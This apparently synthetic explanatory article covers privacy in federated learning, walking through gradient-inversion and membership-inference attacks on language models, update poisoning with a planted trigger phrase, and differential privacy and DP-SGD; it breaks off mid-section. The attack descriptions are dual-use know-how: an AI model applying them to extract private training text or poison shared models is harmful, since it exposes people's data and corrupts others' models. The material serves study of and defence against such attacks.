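# Differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and blockchains in decentralised machine learning

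## How training without pooled data works, and what it leaks

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate holders. Each holder, or client, computes a change to the model from its own records and sends only that change, called an update, to an aggregator, which combines the updates into the model's next version. Researchers at Google introduced the method in 2016 with mobile phones in mind, because what people type and photograph is useful for training but awkward to collect. By 2019, Google was using it in its Gboard keyboard and Apple in its QuickType keyboard, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). There were also proposals to apply it to hospital records, drug discovery and reinsurance.

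Leaving records where they are does not by itself keep them private, because model updates and the finished model are both computed from the data and can reveal it. The parties may also have no reason to trust one another. Differential privacy (adding carefully measured noise), homomorphic encryption (computing on encrypted numbers) and blockchains (shared records that nobody can alter unnoticed) each address part of these problems. Which part depends on what happens in a round of training and who can observe it.

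### One round of federated averaging

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's predictions are. The gradient lists how steeply the loss rises with each parameter, and a training step moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated averaging, the standard procedure for doing this across many clients.

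1. The aggregator picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current parameters, w.
2. Each chosen client k trains on its own n_k records. For each small batch of records it replaces w with w − η × gradient, where η is a small step size, and it may go through its records several times.
3. The client sends back the parameters it ends with, w_k, or equivalently its update, Δ_k = w_k − w.
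4. The aggregator averages the results, weighting each client by its share of the n records that took part in the round:

w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k = w + Σ (n_k / n) · Δ_k

Suppose three hospitals train a model with only two parameters, currently w = (0.50, −0.20).

| Hospital | Records | Weight | Update | Weighted update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.1 | (0.40, −0.10) | (0.04, −0.01) |
| B | 300 | 0.3 | (−0.20, 0.10) | (−0.06, 0.03) |
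| C | 600 | 0.6 | (0.10, 0.00) | (0.06, 0.00) |

The weighted updates add up to (0.04, 0.02), so the new model is (0.54, −0.18). Hospital A sent the largest of the three updates, but it has only a tenth of the records, so its update moves the first parameter by only 0.04.

If every client takes a single step over all its data, the update is the gradient times −η, and the procedure is ordinary gradient descent spread over several machines. Longer local training saves communication, which is the scarce resource on phones. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds with it than with the one-step version. Averaging separately trained networks works only because the clients start each round from the same parameters. When the same researchers trained two digit-recognition networks on different sets of 600 images from different random starting points, the average of the two was useless.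 When the networks shared a starting point, their average had a lower loss on the full training set than either network alone.

### Hospitals, phones and the word "decentralised"

Ten hospitals and ten million phones can run the same algorithm, but under very different conditions. Avent and colleagues use the term cross-silo for settings where the clients are organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them. These clients are individually identifiable, nearly always online and able to take part in every round. In the cross-device setting there may be up to ten billion devices, of which the aggregator picks perhaps 50 to 5,000 for a round. At least 5% of those drop out before the round ends, because a battery runs low or the wi-fi fails, and a given phone will probably take part only once. A cryptographic protocol that waits for every participant to answer is therefore unworkable with phones, though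 only inconvenient with hospitals.

The two settings also differ in whose privacy is at stake. A hospital's update mixes the records of many patients, whereas a phone's update usually comes from one person (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026, *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection*). Hiding a phone's contribution therefore usually hides one person's data. A hospital's patients may need protection from other hospitals, from the aggregator and from whoever reads the final model, and hiding the hospital's total contribution is neither necessary nor sufficient to provide all of that protection.

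"Decentralised" has at least three meanings, and papers switch between them. It can mean that the data stays local, which is true of all federated learning, even when one company runs the system from one server. It can mean that no single party does the aggregating, because clients exchange models directly with their neighbours, several servers share the work, or a program on a blockchain carries it out. Avent and colleagues define federated learning as having a central coordinator, and treat peer-to-peer training as a separate subject. "Decentralised" can also mean that anyone with a computer may join without approval. A consortium of banks could do without a central aggregator and still admit nobody new. The case for a blockchain rests mostly on the absence of a coordinator whom everyone trusts, since local data alone is no reason to use one. *Privacy-preserving in Blockchain-based Federated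 Learning Systems* (Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2024) lists the lack of such a coordinator among the weaknesses of ordinary federated learning.

### Who sees what

In the plain version of the protocol, the aggregator sees the most, because it receives every individual update and knows which client sent it. Clients see each new model and can subtract the old one to get the combined update, which is (0.04, 0.02) in the example. The public sees the final model the consortium releases, or perhaps only the model's answers to queries.

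McMahan and colleagues acknowledged that clients must still place some trust in the aggregator. They pointed out that an update can never contain more information than the data it came from and generally contains much less. That is correct, but the limit is weak, as a footnote in their own paper shows. In a simple text model with one parameter per vocabulary word, the gradient is exactly zero for any word that never occurs in the client's text, so the non-zero entries identify the words the user typed.

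What a party can extract also depends on whether it follows the protocol. An honest-but-curious party does, but studies whatever it legitimately receives. Most published attacks assume an aggregator of this kind, and a rogue employee or an intruder on the aggregator's machine would see the same data. A malicious party departs from the protocol. A malicious aggregator, for instance, can send clients altered parameters that make their updates more revealing. *Uncovering Gradient Inversion Risks in Practical Language Model Training* (2025) describes an attack of this type, DECEPTICONS, which recovers private text from the language model GPT-2. Clients who inspect the model they receive might notice such tampering, but they cannot detect an aggregator that only studies their updates.

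Secure aggregation is a protocol that reveals the sum of the clients' updates but no individual update. It protects a client only if enough of the other clients do not collude. If the three hospitals use it, B and C can still recover A's update by pooling what they know. They compare the two models to get the combined update, (0.04, 0.02), then subtract the sum of their own weighted contributions, (0.00, 0.03). This leaves A's weighted contribution, (0.04, −0.01). Because they know that A's weight is 0.1, they can recover its update exactly.

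### Rebuilding training examples from an update

Gradient inversion reconstructs training examples from an update. In early attacks, the attacker invented dummy data, computed the gradient it would produce, and adjusted the data until that gradient matched the real one. Newer attacks on language models rely on linear algebra.

Most of a neural network consists of layers that multiply an input x by a matrix of weights W and may add a bias b. For one input, the gradient for W is the product of x and an error signal δ that comes back from the later layers. If x = (2, −1, 3) and δ = (0.5, −0.2), the gradient for W has two columns, (1, −0.5, 1.5) and (−0.4, 0.2, −0.6), which are both multiples of x. The gradient for b is δ itself, so the aggregator can divide the first column by 0.5 to recover x exactly, without any optimisation.

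When a batch contains many inputs, each column is a mixture of them. The columns still lie in the subspace that the inputs span, which is smaller than the full space as long as there are fewer inputs than dimensions. In a language model, the inputs are tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model represents each one as a vector called an embedding. The attacker looks for tokens whose embeddings lie in that subspace.

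Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, tested how well this works on Gemma-3-4B-IT, an open language model from Google with four billion parameters. Their attacker is an honest-but-curious aggregator that knows the model, the number of sequences in the batch and their lengths. It recovers the text one token at a time, starting from 500 random embeddings for each position. It adjusts each embedding over up to 3,000 steps so that the model's internal vectors in the first 15 layers move into the subspaces given by the gradient. It then keeps the best result and looks up the nearest token in the vocabulary. The researchers used 16-token passages from Wikipedia articles as the private data and tested ten batches for each setting. The scores below are ROUGE-1, which measures the overlap between recovered and true tokens regardless of order, with 100 for a complete match. For the two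 right-hand columns, the researchers added random noise with standard deviation σ to every entry of the gradient before the attacker saw it.

| Sequences in the batch | No noise | σ = 0.0001 | σ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.8 | 94.1 | 71.1 |
| 2 | 98.9 | 49.6 | 38.1 |
| 4 | 99.1 | 42.2 | 27.8 |
| 8 | 92.2 | 27.8 | 19.4 |

Without noise, an attacker can easily recover the text. The noisy columns matter more, because an earlier attack, DAGER, scored 93.7 on a single clean sequence but zero once Kalikman and colleagues added any noise. Anyone who had tested a defence against DAGER would have thought a trace of noise was enough. Training also tolerates the noise levels in the table. In a separate fine-tuning test, accuracy hardly fell until σ passed 0.01. Differential privacy uses similar noise, but σ alone gives no privacy guarantee.

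The attack fails once the number of tokens in the batch reaches the width of the model's internal vectors, because the subspace then fills the whole space and every candidate fits. The experiment's eight sequences of 16 tokens make 128 tokens, well below the width of 4,096 in a model such as Llama3-8B. Long texts alone don't protect against the attack. At a low noise level (σ = 0.00005), it scored 91.2 on one passage of 128 tokens and 39.7 on eight passages of 16 tokens. Kalikman and colleagues attacked the gradient of a single batch, which is an easier target than an update after many local steps, and they did not test secure aggregation.

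Many federated language-model projects save bandwidth by freezing the main model and training only adapters, which are small extra modules. These small updates can still leak training text. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered short sentences almost perfectly from adapter gradients of Qwen2.5-7B, in batches of up to 128, though they ran only the first two layers of the models they attacked. With GPT2-Large, the same attack recovered nothing at batches of 64 on two of three datasets. The number of tokens it can recover is at most the width of the adapter's narrowest layer, so a sufficiently thin adapter limits what this attack can recover.

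### Deciding whether a record was used

In membership inference, the attacker already holds a record and wants only to know whether the model trained on it. This can still be harmful: if the training data came from the patients of an HIV clinic, confidently identifying someone's record as training data reveals their diagnosis. The usual clue is that a model has a lower loss on examples it has trained on.

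Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models*, examined whether someone with only the released model can tell which texts it was trained on. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, for three passes over 10,000 texts, and compared those texts with 10,000 similar ones left out of the training. Their attacker can obtain the loss on each token from both the fine-tuned model and the original. Fine-tuning lowered the loss by an average of 0.393 for the training texts and 0.331 for the others. This difference is real but small, and a few specialist words with enormous changes in loss can easily hide it. The attack therefore slides short windows along the text and counts the share in which the fine-tuned model has the lower loss, so that each word affects only a few windows.

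The attack's AUC averaged 0.839 over eleven datasets. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of non-members, the attack caught 14.6% of members, compared with 5.2% for the best earlier method.

How serious that is depends on what share of the people tested were in the training data. If half were, about 94% of the people the attack flags would be members. If only 100 out of 10,000 were, the attack would flag about 15 of those 100 and 99 of the other 9,900, so only about 13% of the people flagged would be members. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports the same problem with LiRA, one of the strongest known attacks. LiRA's near-perfect precision falls substantially when the proportion of members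 is realistic and the model has not overfitted its training data.

There is also good evidence that some models resist membership inference. LiRA trains many reference models, some with the record in question and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models, of 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and never reached an AUC of 0.7 against language models trained for a single pass over their data. For a model with 44 million parameters, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744 when it was trained twice on half the data instead of once on all of it. Membership inference is therefore weak against a single pass over a huge public corpus and much stronger against repeated passes over a small private one, which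 is closer to how most federated projects train.

The aggregator can identify training texts more accurately than the public can, because it has the updates. In *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated 30 clients with batches of 16 and tested whether a given text was in one client's current batch. Their attack computes the text's internal vector and measures how far it lies from the subspace of that client's gradient, using the same algebra as gradient inversion. In tests on Llama3-8B with 100 members and 100 non-members, the AUC ranged from 0.73 to 1.00 depending on the dataset, while the best of seven older attacks stayed below 0.6. The perfect scores came from short texts and the lowest from long film reviews. The researchers expect wider models to leak more, but on the film reviews the AUC did not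 rise steadily with width. It was 0.81 for the small model BERT-Base, 0.73 for Llama3-8B and 0.87 for Qwen2.5-14B.

### Poisoning

Clients can be attackers as well as victims. Poisoning means submitting data or updates designed to damage the model or plant a hidden behaviour in it, such as making a spam filter let through any message containing a certain phrase. A client can mislabel its records and then train on them as normal, or it can skip the training and submit whatever update it likes.

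The second route is very powerful against a plain average. In the example, the contributions of B and C to the first parameter cancel out. If hospital A wants that parameter to be 2.00 instead of 0.54, it sends an update of 15 instead of 0.40, which its weight of 0.1 scales to the required change of 1.50. It could also raise its weight from 0.1 to 0.91 by falsely claiming 9,100 records instead of 100. An aggregator that sees individual updates would spot a 15 among values below one, but hiding the updates to protect the clients removes this check. Open membership increases the risk, since one attacker can enrol as a thousand clients.

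### Keys, hashes and signatures

Three standard tools of cryptography recur in nearly every proposal for dealing with these problems.

In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the matching secret key can decrypt it. If clients encrypt their updates with the aggregator's public key, eavesdroppers on the network can't read them, but the aggregator still decrypts and reads each update.

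A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, the slightest change gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same fingerprint. A client can therefore publish the fingerprint of an update now and reveal the update later, and everyone can check that the two match. A fingerprint does not reliably hide its file, because if there are only a few thousand possible files, an attacker can hash them all and compare.

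A digital signature reverses the roles of the two keys used in public-key encryption. The sender signs with the secret key, and anyone can verify the signature with the public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key approved exactly this message, but the message could still be a poisoned update.

### Three questions

The released model can reveal information about individual people, as can every intermediate model that clients receive in plain federated averaging. Differential privacy reduces this risk by limiting how much one person's data can change the probability of any result. The limit holds for anyone who reads the result, but if the aggregator adds the noise, it sees the updates before the noise is added.

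Homomorphic encryption lets the aggregator add up updates that it cannot read, which prevents it from using gradient inversion as long as nobody gives it the secret key. This protection ends with decryption. As Yıldırım and colleagues stress, a model trained entirely under encryption can reveal its training data once someone publishes it unencrypted, so neither encryption nor noise can replace the other.

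If the parties trust a coordinator, its log is enough to show who submitted what and when. Otherwise, a blockchain gives them a shared record of signed fingerprints that no single member can alter afterwards. The blockchain does not check whether the submitted values are honest, so it would preserve hospital A's false 15 just as it would an honest 0.40.

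## Differential privacy: the definition and the arithmetic of noise

A small amount of noise defeated the DAGER attack, but not TIGER. Differential privacy replaces this trial and error with a mathematical limit that holds for every attack, including future ones. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006. The limit applies to the procedure that produces a result, so nobody can tell from a published number or model alone whether the procedure was differentially private.

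### The definition

Let M be a procedure that takes a dataset and returns a partly random result, such as a noisy count or a model trained with noise. Let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets, which differ only in one person's data. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged. The probabilities come entirely from the randomness in M, since the data is fixed.

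S can represent any harm, such as the set of all models that would lead an insurer to conclude that a certain patient has HIV. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, training is at most 1.105 times as likely to produce such a model with her record as without it. At ε = 1, the factor is 2.7. At ε = 0, the result could not depend on the data at all, so any useful result requires some loss of privacy.

When δ = 0, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy. A positive δ allows rare results that exceed the e^ε limit by any amount. A procedure that publishes each person's complete record with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the definition even with ε = 0. With a million people and δ = 10⁻⁵, it would expose ten of them on average. δ should therefore be much smaller than one divided by the number of people.

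### Records, people and institutions

The guarantee covers only the difference between neighbouring datasets, so whoever defines "neighbouring" decides what it protects.

| Protected unit | Neighbouring datasets differ in | What the result may still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Record | One hospital visit | That a patient comes in three times a week |
| Person | Everything about one patient | What is typical of one hospital's patients |
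| Institution | Everything one hospital holds | Patterns that the hospitals share |

In their draft *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* for NIST, the US standards agency, Near and Darais (2023) consider the choice of what to protect more important in many ways than ε. They point out that protecting single taxi trips does not hide where a regular passenger lives, and they recommend protecting everything about a person by default.

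Hiding a whole hospital's contribution takes far more noise than hiding a single patient's, and the extra noise is worthwhile only if the hospital's contribution must be kept secret.

Definitions also differ on whether two datasets are neighbours when one person is added or removed, or when one person is replaced with another. A replacement is a removal followed by an addition, so a mechanism with a pure guarantee of ε under the first definition may have a guarantee of only 2ε under the second.

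### What ε means for an attacker

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether someone's record was in the training data. By Bayes' rule, the result multiplies the attacker's odds by the ratio of its probabilities with and without that record. Pure differential privacy caps this ratio:

odds after the release ≤ e^ε × odds before it

*Quantifying identifiability to choose and audit ε in differentially private deep learning* (2021) gives an upper bound of 1/(1 + e^−ε) on the attacker's belief when the prior belief is 50%. The table gives the upper bound for three prior beliefs.

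| ε | From 1% | From 10% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 10.9% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7% | 23.2% | 73.1% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 85.8% | 98.2% |
| 8 | 96.8% | 99.7% | 99.97% |

The 50% column understates how much a large ε can reveal, because an attacker's confidence can rise by at most 50 percentage points from there. *Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (2025) shows that the largest possible increase starts from a prior of 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). From that prior, the attacker's confidence can rise from 38% to 62% at ε = 1, and from 1.8% to 98.2% at ε = 8.

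These are upper bounds, and real attacks may fall well short of them. The bounds hold even against an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset and exactly how the procedure works.

The definition also limits an attack's true-positive rate, the share of members it catches, to e^ε times its false-positive rate, plus δ. The attack by Chen, Du and colleagues on fine-tuned language models caught 14.6% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. At that false-positive rate, pure differential privacy with ε = 1 would have limited the attack to 2.7% of members. With ε = 4 the limit is 55%, so the guarantee would not have ruled out the attack's result.

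There is no agreed threshold for an acceptable ε. Near and Darais wrote that ε ≤ 1 gives strong protection in most cases, but they found the evidence less clear for the values between 1 and 20 that many deployments use, because the effect depends heavily on the situation. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) lists research that used ε = 0.1 and research that accepted anything below 10. At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000. One way to choose ε, described in *Setting the Privacy Budget in Differential Privacy by Bounding Adversaries' Odds* (2026), is for an agency to decide how far a release may raise an attacker's odds and then calculate ε from that limit. In the simple case above, letting the odds double gives ε = 0.69, and letting them triple gives 1.10.

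### Sensitivity and noise

The noise must be large enough to mask the most that one person's data can change the exact result, which is called the sensitivity, Δ. One patient changes a count of patients by at most 1, so Δ = 1. A total of hospital bills has no such limit until each patient's contribution is capped. A cap of €10,000 makes Δ = 10,000. DP-SGD, the standard method of training a model with differential privacy, clips gradients to impose the same kind of limit.

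The Laplace mechanism adds noise x with probability density (1/2b) · e^(−|x|/b), where the scale is b = Δ/ε. Suppose a hospital has 130 patients with some diagnosis and publishes the count with ε = 0.5. One patient changes the count by at most 1, so Δ = 1 and the scale is 1/0.5 = 2. The standard deviation is √2 × 2, or about 2.8, and the published number falls within 6 of the true count 95% of the time.

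To check the guarantee, suppose the hospital publishes 128. The density of that result is 0.092 if the true count is 130, and 0.056 if one more patient makes it 131. The ratio is 1.65, which is e^0.5. No other published value gives a larger ratio, because the distances from any value to 130 and to 131 differ by at most 1.

The noise does not depend on the size of the dataset. An error of 6 hardly matters for a count of 13,000, but makes a count of 4 useless. Statistics from large datasets can therefore be both private and accurate, while those on rare diseases or from small hospitals often cannot.

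The Gaussian mechanism adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. It cannot satisfy pure differential privacy, because a result far out in the tail can be arbitrarily many times more likely under one dataset than under its neighbour. The guarantee therefore needs a positive δ to cover those rare results.

The Gaussian mechanism can add much less noise than the Laplace mechanism when the result is a long list of numbers, such as an update. Laplace noise must be scaled to the L1 sensitivity, which adds up the absolute changes in all the entries. Gaussian noise need only be scaled to the L2 sensitivity, the straight-line length of the change. If one person can shift each of a million parameters by 0.001, the L1 sensitivity is 1,000 and the L2 sensitivity is 1. Pure differential privacy with ε = 1 then requires Laplace noise of scale 1,000 on every parameter. Gaussian noise with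 σ = 4 gives ε = 0.93 at δ = 10⁻⁵, according to the conversion table in *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026).

### Post-processing, groups and repeated releases

Some consequences of the definition hold for every mechanism, as the textbook chapter *Differential Privacy* (2024) explains.

Post-processing cannot weaken the guarantee. Anyone may round a noisy count, combine it with other public information or feed it into another program, as long as they do not go back to the original data. A consortium can therefore add noise once, to the model itself, and let people query it as often as they like. Yıldırım and colleagues chose this approach because adding noise to each answer instead would use up more privacy with every query.

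Group privacy extends a guarantee for one person to several. Changing k people's data takes k steps from neighbour to neighbour, and each step multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^ε. A pure guarantee of ε per person therefore becomes kε for a group of k. With ε = 0.5 per person, a family of four has a weaker joint guarantee of ε = 2. Likewise, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 per hospital visit becomes ε = 4 for a patient with 40 visits. When δ is positive, it also grows by more than a factor of k.

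Composition covers repeated releases from the same data. If each release satisfies its own guarantee, adding up the ε values and the δ values gives a valid guarantee for all the releases together, even if analysts choose later analyses after seeing earlier results. An organisation with a privacy budget of ε = 1 could run ten analyses at ε = 0.1. Privacy loss accumulates because independent noise averages out. If the hospital published its count 100 times with fresh noise at ε = 0.5, for a total ε of 50, anyone could average the results and cut the standard deviation from 2.8 to 0.28, which would almost always reveal the exact number.

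### Why adding up ε is wasteful

Training a model may take thousands of noisy steps. Adding up their individual privacy loss bounds greatly overestimates the total loss, because it assumes that every step reveals nearly the maximum and that all the steps favour the same conclusion about whether a person's data was included.

The privacy loss of a result is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under D to its probability under D′. The loss varies with the noise, so a result can make either the true dataset D or its neighbour D′ look more likely. With Gaussian noise, the loss at each step follows a normal distribution with mean μ²/2 and standard deviation μ, where μ = Δ/σ. Over k steps, the mean grows by a factor of k, but the standard deviation grows by a factor of only √k. With μ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the total loss has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, so it hardly ever exceeds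 5.

Newer versions of differential privacy keep track of how the loss varies.

- Rényi differential privacy limits an average of the probability ratio, in place of its maximum. The Rényi divergence of order λ is (1/(λ − 1)) · ln E[(P/Q)^λ], where P and Q are the probabilities of a result under the two datasets and the average is over results drawn from Q. A larger λ gives more weight to rare, revealing results. The limits for each λ add up across steps.
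- Zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP) requires this divergence to be at most ρλ for every λ above 1, so that one number, ρ, describes the whole curve. Gaussian noise gives ρ = Δ²/(2σ²), and the ρ values add up.
- Gaussian differential privacy means that telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a standard normal distribution or from one shifted by μ. Steps combine as μ = √(μ₁² + μ₂² + …).

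Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, set out the formulas for converting ρ and μ back to ε. For Gaussian differential privacy the conversion is exact:

δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For steps with μ = 0.01 and a total δ of 10⁻⁵, these formulas give the following values of ε.

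| Steps | Adding up ε | zCDP | Gaussian differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| 10,000 | 490 | 4.7 | 4.4 |

The noise is the same in every column. Taking a hundred times as many steps multiplies the simple sum by about 125, but the Gaussian figure by only 13. A consortium that relied on the simple sum would either give up on the training or add far more noise than it needed. zCDP gives a slightly higher figure than Gaussian differential privacy because it keeps less information about the Gaussian mechanism. For more complicated algorithms such as DP-SGD, programs called numerical accountants compute the guarantee directly.

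### One pair of numbers can mislead

A mechanism usually satisfies a curve of (ε, δ) pairs, and a report that gives only one pair leaves out much of the guarantee. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) examines an image classifier trained with DP-SGD. The full curve implies that a membership-inference attack with a 10% false-positive rate can identify at most 61% of the training examples, while the single pair at δ = 10⁻⁵ gives a limit of 99.95%.

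For the same protection, ε also depends on the choice of δ. Near and Darais convert ρ = 0.1 to ε = 1.45 at δ = 10⁻² and to ε = 4.39 at δ = 10⁻²⁰. Gomez and colleagues found that a mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

The 2020 US census is the best-known example. The Census Bureau announced ε = 19.61 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ for the population counts that states use to draw electoral districts, which critics took as evidence of weak protection. Terada and colleagues found that the Bureau had converted the ρ values for people (2.56) and housing units (0.07) to ε separately, then added the results (17.14 and 2.47). Adding the ρ values before converting gives ε = 17.44.

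Even that figure understates the protection. If an attacker accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, the announced pair allows a true-positive rate close to 100%. The original zCDP guarantee caps it at about 70%, the same as pure differential privacy with ε = 4.25. The critics still have a point, because 70% is high, and at a false-positive rate of 5% the cap rises to about 95%. The guarantee also doesn't cover the figures the Bureau released without noise, which include each state's total population.

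### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy still lets people learn facts about a population and apply them to its members. In an example from Near and Darais, noisy sales data might show that most people named Joe like pumpkin spice lattes. Anyone could then guess that a particular Joe likes them, whether or not his purchases were in the data. Similarly, if a medical model links a symptom to a disease, people could guess that any patient with the symptom has the disease, including patients who never contributed data.

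The guarantee therefore limits how far an attacker's conclusions can differ from those the attacker would have reached without that person's data. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) proves that, under pure differential privacy, the two differ by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever the attacker believed beforehand. This bound means little when ε is large, since at ε = 19.61 the factor exceeds 300 million.

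### Judging a claimed guarantee

In March 2025, NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) as Special Publication 800-226. The guidelines are meant to help buyers assess software vendors' promises, such as a promise that nobody will be able to re-identify a person in a database. The draft arranged the considerations as a pyramid, with ε at the top and the protected unit just below it. The lower layers include the correctness of the software, the security of the raw data and who can be trusted with that data. Each layer depends on those beneath it.

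Suppose a group of hospitals advertises a model trained with "ε = 1". The claim is incomplete without δ and the protected unit. The guarantee could cover one visit or one patient, and one round of training or all of them. If it means pure differential privacy for each of 100 rounds, the total ε could be as high as 100. If the hospitals accounted for the noise with zCDP or Gaussian differential privacy, they should also publish ρ or μ, so that others can convert it to ε at a δ of their choice. Near and Darais suggest δ = 10⁻⁵ for most conversions. This value is safer than it looks for a large dataset, because neither zCDP nor Gaussian differential privacy allows the sudden exposure of a whole record.

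A buyer should also ask what else the hospitals have released, because noise in the model does not protect exact statistics about the same patients. The guarantee is also worthless if someone steals the raw records. Near and Darais advise against writing one's own implementation because mistakes are easy to make and hard to notice; a well-tested library is safer.

Attacking the model is a useful check, but it can only disprove a privacy claim. If an attack succeeds more often than ε and δ allow, the claim is wrong. If it fails, a better attack might still succeed. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the final NIST guidelines also say audits cannot prove a guarantee. The paper calculates that with 1,000 training records and a false-positive rate of one in a thousand, a test reliably detects a leak only if at least four to seven records are exposed, depending on how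 the leak is modelled, even if the attack finds every exposed record.

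## Training a model with differential privacy

The standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy is still differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), presented in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi et al., 2016). It limits each record's influence at every step of training. Training the network normally and adding noise to the finished parameters would be simpler, but nobody has a useful limit on how far one record can move those parameters. The noise would have to cover the worst case, which would ruin the model.

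### One step of DP-SGD

1. Put each of the N records into the batch independently with probability q, which gives an expected batch size of B = qN.
2. Compute the gradient g separately for each record in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient to a fixed maximum length C by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every entry of the sum, and divide by B.
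5. Move the parameters a small step in the opposite direction.
6. Add the step's privacy loss to the account, and stop when the privacy budget runs out.

Suppose the clipping threshold C is 1 and the two records in a batch have gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, −0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5 and stays as it is. The clipped gradients sum to (0.9, 0.4). Adding or removing any one record changes this sum by a vector of length at most C, so the L2 sensitivity is C and the Gaussian mechanism applies.

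The number σ is called the noise multiplier. With σ = 4, the noise would be much larger than the summed gradients of this batch of two. In a batch of 10,000 records, the noise is no larger but the clipped gradients can add up to a length of 10,000, so private training works better with very large batches.

### Why random batches strengthen the guarantee

A training step reveals nothing about a patient whose record is not in the batch, so every patient is protected if an attacker cannot tell whose records are in it.

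Suppose a step has a guarantee of ε for the records in its batch, and let P be the probability of some result when a certain patient's record plays no part. If she is in the dataset, her record enters the batch with probability q, so the probability of that result is at most

(1 − q) · P + q · e^ε · P = P · (1 + q(e^ε − 1))

Training on a random sample of the records strengthens the privacy guarantee. The factor e^ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. With ε = 1 and a probability q = 0.01 of including each record, sampling reduces this factor from 2.7 to 1.017, which corresponds to ε = 0.017. When ε is small, sampling multiplies ε by roughly q.

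Abadi and colleagues calculated that 10,000 steps with q = 0.01 and σ = 4 give a total ε of 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the batches followed a public schedule, with each record used in every hundredth step, the formula for Gaussian differential privacy would give an ε of about 13 for the same noise and δ.

Programs do not always sample records the way the proof assumes. Abadi and colleagues analysed independent sampling, but in practice they shuffled the records and split them into equal-sized batches for speed.

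### From records to people

A phone in federated averaging takes many gradient steps on its owner's data before it sends an update. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models*, applied differential privacy to whole users instead of single records. Each client clips its entire update to a maximum length C, and the aggregator adds noise in proportion to C to the sum of the updates. One phone can then shift the sum by at most C in a round, however many messages its owner has typed. They found that, with enough users, privacy requires extra computation but hardly reduces accuracy.

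Clipping also limits poisoning. It would cut hospital A's false update of 15 to C, provided someone checks that A clips its update. Weighting clients by their number of records would weaken both protections, so Google's keyboard training gives every phone the same weight.

Hospitals that need to protect only their patients, and not their own total contributions, can run DP-SGD internally and clip each patient's gradient.

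### Noise that partly cancels

An aggregator cannot draw a secret random sample of phones, because a phone is available only when it is charging and on an unmetered network (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*). Without random sampling, DP-SGD loses most of its advantage.

*Practical and Private (Deep) Learning without Sampling or Shuffling* (2021) introduced DP-FTRL, which avoids this problem by changing where the noise is added. FTRL stands for "follow the regularised leader", an older optimisation method. In the simplest case, the model after t rounds is the starting model plus the running total of all the updates, so the noise in that total matters more than the noise in any one round. If the noise in each round is independent, then after 1,024 rounds the noise in the total has a standard deviation √1,024 = 32 times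 that of a single round.

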